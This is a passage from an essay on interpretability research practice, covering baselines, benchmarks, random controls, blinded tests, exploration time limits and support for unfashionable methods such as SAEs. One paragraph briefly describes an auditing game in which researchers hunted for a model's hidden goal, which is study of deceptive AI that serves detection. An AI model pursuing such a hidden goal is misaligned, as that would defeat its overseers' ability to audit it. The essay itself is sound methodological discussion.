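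These are better reasons for not letting one early test decide a method's fate than for skipping the test. The DeepMind team also allows tasks that measure understanding directly. A researcher who claims to know why a model does something can predict what a particular change to its activations will do, then make the change to check. This is a modest requirement for curiosity-driven work, and Ngo's examples would meet it, since astronomers were predicting eclipses long before anyone found a practical use for Newton's laws. Ngo conceded in 2023 that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

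#### Baselines and controls

A strong baseline is the simplest remedy, though Kantamneni and Engels's experience shows that researchers have to work hard to find one. A baseline can also change what a success shows, and Marks distinguishes two cases. In one, a linear probe found the same dataset faults as an SAE, so the credit moved from SAEs to another way of studying the model's activations. In the other, an ordinary search through the training documents did well in his auditing game, which showed that the task needed interpretability less than he had thought.

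Shared benchmarks would make such comparisons routine. Olah and his colleague Adam Jermyn have argued against imposing them too soon, because a field still working out its goals needs room to explore without fixed measures. Potts is sympathetic but thinks a field without benchmarks is open to fashion, since popular groups get attention whatever they do, while an unknown researcher with a strange idea can't show that it works. He adds that his group built *AxBench* in a few months with very little money, so a rich laboratory could afford to replace its benchmarks constantly instead of letting people tune their methods to one. Potts has an obvious interest in benchmarks being valued, but his argument holds up fairly well. Discovery is the harder problem, because there are still few good baselines to put in a benchmark for it.

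Comparing a method with baselines also can't reveal that it works for a different reason than researchers think. Nanda gave Wiblin the example of ROME, the fact-editing method. After an edit, the model says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and gives directions to match. ROME may have replaced the old fact, or it may have added the new one strongly enough to override it. Follow-up work supports the second explanation. If a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, an edited model may answer "Rome". A benchmark that only counted successful edits would not have revealed this.

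Random controls address part of that gap, and researchers could already have run the kind in 2024 that Korznikov and colleagues ran in 2026. But a control that preserves some real structure can be hard to interpret, as with saliency maps.

#### Blinding and time limits

Blinded tests, such as the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran, stop researchers from finding what they already expect. But someone has to build the test, and it can contain shortcuts. The DeepMind team admired the game but noted that the investigators had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search for them. A real hidden goal might leave no such documents. Written predictions like Casper's are an easier safeguard. They stop people from deciding afterwards that a disappointing paper was what they had hoped for, though they don't hide the answer from anyone.

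DeepMind's team also limits the time it spends on exploration. It aims to know within two weeks whether an idea shows promise, and advises others to extend the limit only once if they still have no task to test the idea on. But a few slow projects may be worth more than all the quick ones together. Suppose a researcher can try either 26 two-week ideas or two six-month ideas in a year, and one idea in ten works. If a quick success is worth 1 and a slow one is worth 10, the quick ideas are worth 2.6 on average and the slow ones 2. If a slow success is worth 50, the slow ideas are worth 10 on average.

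Nobody knows which numbers are realistic, and the DeepMind team grants that the objection might be right. Its members disagree about how much open-ended work to do. The team replies that the limit is mainly a reminder to decide whether to continue, and it accepts longer limits for work such as designing new architectures. With those allowances, the rule is sensible for one researcher's side project, but it would have been a bad rule for the whole field in 2023, when SAEs showed plenty of promise but had no practical results.

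#### Protecting the minority

The last remedy is to keep some people working on unfashionable methods. Potts thinks the evidence in 2024 called for the field to pursue a range of approaches, and Nanda told Wiblin that he also wants a diversity of approaches. The DeepMind team agrees that some of the field should keep pursuing curiosity-driven science, though it thinks such work is already over-represented because researchers enjoy it. This remedy would have helped critics of SAEs in 2024 and might now help the people still improving SAEs.

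But protection can also keep a weak idea alive. Potts, who trained as a linguist, mentions Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program, presented in a 1995 book. Linguists joke that after thirty years of intense study it is still only a programme. Researchers are also hard to reassign. Nanda expects he would be much less effective in another field because his temperament suits interpretability, so funders who want more variety may have to recruit different people instead of redirecting the ones they have.

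Somebody also has to choose which unpopular ideas to protect, and the people best placed to judge them are often those who stopped working on them. DeepMind's March 2025 post partly addresses this by naming the kinds of progress that could bring the team back to SAEs. Conversely, a funder could ask researchers on a protected project to state at the outset which results would be reason to stop.
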